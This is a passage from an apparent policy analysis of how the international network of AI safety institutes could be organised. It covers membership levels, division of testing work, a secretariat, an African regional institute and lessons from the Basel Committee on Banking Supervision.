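The main argument against the change is that it weakens the centre's independence. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating decisions on model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Secrecy makes cooperation between institutes especially hard, because foreign testers can't check a result without seeing how the centre obtained it.

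The halt on publishing doesn't seem to have ended the centre's role in the Network, since the members completed their joint guidance in July, a month after the halt began. But that guidance covers methods, and the centre might find it much harder to publish a joint test that names a dangerous American model.

Foreign partners may also be unsure whom they are dealing with. This is an inference, as no foreign institute seems to have complained in public. If the Australian institute wanted to plan a joint cyber test, the acting head of the centre at NIST could agree to it, but a White House official might later stop it, and the Australians may not know which official to ask. A formal move to the White House would at least make it clear which office to contact.

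The informal arrangement also depends on who holds which post. The three officials from the centre were supposed to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Trump has since replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The officials may now report to Davies instead, but she may also have different plans for the centre.

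A testing body can keep its independence while having a close link to a head of government. Jade Leung works for both the UK institute and the British prime minister, and the institute still publishes test results. Both her roles are public, so foreign partners know about the link.

### Should some members have more say than others?

Most proposals for reorganising the Network date from 2024, before its first meeting. The members have since tried parts of several but don't seem to have formally adopted any.

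Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of membership in the Network. Countries with an established institute would be core members, with votes and a duty to help run it. Countries that were only starting work on AI safety would be associate members, who could join working groups but not vote. Companies, universities, international organisations and other governments could be observers and advise on particular projects. CSIS wanted members' influence to match the money, staff and expertise they contributed, and suggested that new members first show they could contribute.

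These rules would save time because fewer governments would have to agree on each decision. They would also let a new institute join one working group without following everything else. International bodies often work this way. The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, for example, has voting members and observers.

Kenya would probably lose most from such a change. It has no institute, so it could drop from full to associate membership and lose its equal say. It might then find it harder to persuade its finance ministry to pay for the testers it would need to become a core member. The Network already has informal levels, since only a few members design and run its tests, but Kenya can at least object to a joint text.

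Levels of membership could also bring in countries that are now outside the Network. Adan and colleagues suggested that China could be an associate member or that individual Chinese institutions could be observers. The UK did something similar at Bletchley Park in 2023, when it invited Chinese officials to some sessions but not others. Adan and colleagues also wanted to keep AI companies out of discussions about the Network's priorities, where the companies might gain too much influence.

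Project groups would save almost as much time without ranking countries. Adan and colleagues proposed groups with a fixed end date, such as one to design a particular test, alongside permanent groups for lasting priorities. Three members might write a draft and the other seven comment on it. If the cooperation goes badly, it ends with the project, without members having to demote a government. The joint tests have worked roughly like this, with different members leading different parts.

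### Dividing the work by subject

*Safer together*, a 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that institutes specialise, for example with some concentrating on responses to incidents while others test models. Each institute could then hire fewer kinds of expert and would compete less with the others for the same people. *AI Safety Institutes* also suggests dividing the work by region.

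Institutes could need far fewer staff if they divided subjects among themselves. Suppose an institute needs two experts each in cyber-attacks, biology, agents and languages. Covering all four subjects alone would take eight people. If four institutes took one subject each and shared their results, each could manage with two specialists, plus perhaps one person who understands the others' reports. Even with that extra person, the four institutes would need 12 people in total instead of 32.

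An institute that relies on others is vulnerable if they stop sharing. *Safer together* warns that a political shift or a diplomatic dispute could cause this, and even the US centre, a founding chair, was absent from the third joint test. A country without its own biology experts would also have to accept its partner's view in talks on biological weapons, because it could not check that view. Two institutes should therefore probably cover each of the most dangerous subjects, even though this reduces the saving.

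The members have tried dividing the work on a small scale, without any institute having to give up a subject. Singapore, Canada and France each wrote about a different open question in testing, and members have contributed their own languages to the joint tests.

Mutual recognition, an idea also in *Safer together*, would go further. All the members would accept a test by one of them, so a company wouldn't have to repeat it in each country. If a test takes a team three weeks, ten separate tests take 30 team-weeks and one shared test takes three. But small changes in method have altered the results of the joint tests, so the members would first need to agree on their methods in more detail. They would also need to see the full results, because a foreign government would find it hard to accept a secret American finding in place of its own test.

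### A permanent secretariat

A secretariat would take routine work off the coordinator and preserve records when officials leave. Adan and colleagues proposed a small one, with permanent posts for the countries with the most developed institutes and one to three rotating posts for others. *Safer together* compares three ways of organising a secretariat. The last column of the table shows how close the Network has come to each.

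| Who runs the secretariat | Main benefit | Main drawback | Tried in the Network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members in turn | Shares the work and the influence | Loses knowledge and changes priorities at each handover | Partly, as the US chaired first and the UK now coordinates, but without a fixed rotation |
| One country | Keeps the same staff and plans | Other members may suspect bias | Partly, through the UK's role in 2026 |
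| An organisation such as the OECD or the UN | Reaches countries without institutes and can share costs fairly | May be slow and pay less attention to the most advanced models | No |

Rotating the leadership would be hardest on small institutes. A member with three international staff could spend most of its year in charge working on other countries' meetings. It might refuse its turn, and the members with the most staff would then keep the job anyway.

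Money is probably not the main obstacle. For example, five people at $150,000 each, including office costs, would cost $750,000 a year. Split equally among ten members, this is $75,000 each, or less than 1% of the US centre's regular budget. Kenya would pay much less if contributions were based on the size of each economy, a possibility Adan and colleagues mention.

Governments may be more worried about losing control. *Informal organizations over time* (2024) describes limits on delegated authority as one of the main advantages informal organisations offer their members. Few governments would feel threatened by a secretariat that only books rooms, keeps minutes and collects comments, but several would worry if it decided which models to test. Members could also lend staff to the secretariat instead of paying for them, though losing even one person would noticeably affect a small institute.

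### An institute for Africa

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute, a yearly African Union forum, and test questions in more than 25 African languages. They cite an index in which only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed showed any evidence of work on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. Africa also has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which makes automated tests of the most advanced models difficult.

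Pooling makes sense in these conditions. If each of Africa's 54 countries hired five testers, they would have 270 in total, more than the UK institute's whole staff, but each team would be too small to do much alone. A regional institute with 30 testers and shared computers could probably test more. Adan and colleagues also thought that an institute in every country might waste resources and that regional ones could represent many countries.

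The EU is the closest precedent for a joint African institute. Its AI Office represents Germany and Italy in the Network, while France also has its own seat. Kenya could similarly keep its seat if an African institute joined. But the AI Office is part of the European Commission, which has a large budget and can enforce EU law. An institute under the African Union would have a smaller budget and weaker enforcement powers.

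The host country could also gain more than the others, because local experts would find it easier to work there and the institute might concentrate on the host's languages. Smaller countries might have nobody on the staff. Reserving some posts for secondees from other countries would help, provided someone pays their salaries. There is no experience yet of how well such an institute would represent the continent.

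The UN offers countries outside the Network another way to take part. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) proposes linking the institutes' work with the UN's scientific panel on AI. This would take little of the institutes' time if the panel only used their published results. It would take more if they had to answer the panel's questions, but governments without their own testers would then have some influence over what the institutes measure.

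### Meetings beside scientific conferences

The Network has tried this idea more than the others, as it already meets beside large machine-learning conferences. CSIS had suggested meeting about every six months, and the Network has met at least that often. Each shared trip saves a tester one return journey, or about two working days under the earlier travel assumptions. The institutes can also show one another their tools, as the UK institute did in Seoul when it presented its new Engineering Playbook.

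Meeting alongside a machine-learning conference suits testers better than negotiators. A lawyer, a diplomat or a member of a standards body has little reason to attend such a conference, so they may read the agreed guidance only after the testers have finished it. The arrangement also saves nothing for a country that sends nobody to the conference. It is unclear whether cost kept Kenya away from the Vancouver meeting.

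CSIS also recommended using the AI summits, which attract ministers and more press. The Network could hold one meeting a year alongside a plenary of the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI. Some of the people who vote on standards would be there, so an institute could present its guidance to them on the same trip. The Network's members don't seem to have tried this.

### What the Basel Committee needed in order to last

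The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has lasted for half a century without a treaty. The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, created it at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt collapsed and left foreign banks with unpaid currency trades. The committee's charter gives its decisions no legal force. It writes common rules, such as how much capital a bank should hold against losses, and relies on its members to apply them at home.

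The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has hosted the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision from the start, providing its offices and secretariat in Basel. Many of the secretariat's staff are on secondment from the committee's members. National supervisors could therefore send experts to discuss banking without also having to run the organisation. The committee has met regularly since February 1975, and Peter Cooke of the Bank of England chaired it from 1977 to 1988. This continuity gave it a long institutional memory, even compared with formal organisations.

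The Basel Committee took 13 years to agree on its first capital rules, and an agreement between two countries helped it get there. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint proposal on bank capital, and other governments had reason to fear that the two largest financial centres would apply it to foreign banks. The committee published its own rules in 1988. Something similar could happen in AI if two institutes agreed on a test that companies had to pass in both countries, but most institutes can't make a company take a test.

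The most important difference between the two bodies is that central banks and supervisors can usually apply an agreement to the banks they oversee, while only the EU's AI Office has comparable powers over AI companies. Central banks are also less exposed to yearly budget decisions than the US centre is. Even so, the committee found that voluntary promises needed checking, and in 2012 it began regular reviews of whether members had adopted its rules properly.

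The committee also excluded many developing countries when it wrote its first capital rules, which they later adopted. China, India, Brazil and several others joined only in 2009, after a financial crisis that the rules had failed to prevent.

The Network could copy the arrangement of a host organisation and seconded staff fairly cheaply. The OECD is a possible host because it already works on AI policy and several Network members' governments belong to it. A secretariat there could keep the drafts, remind members of their promises and publish a yearly list of which members had applied the joint guidance. Giving the other institutes powers like a bank supervisor's would require new laws in each country.
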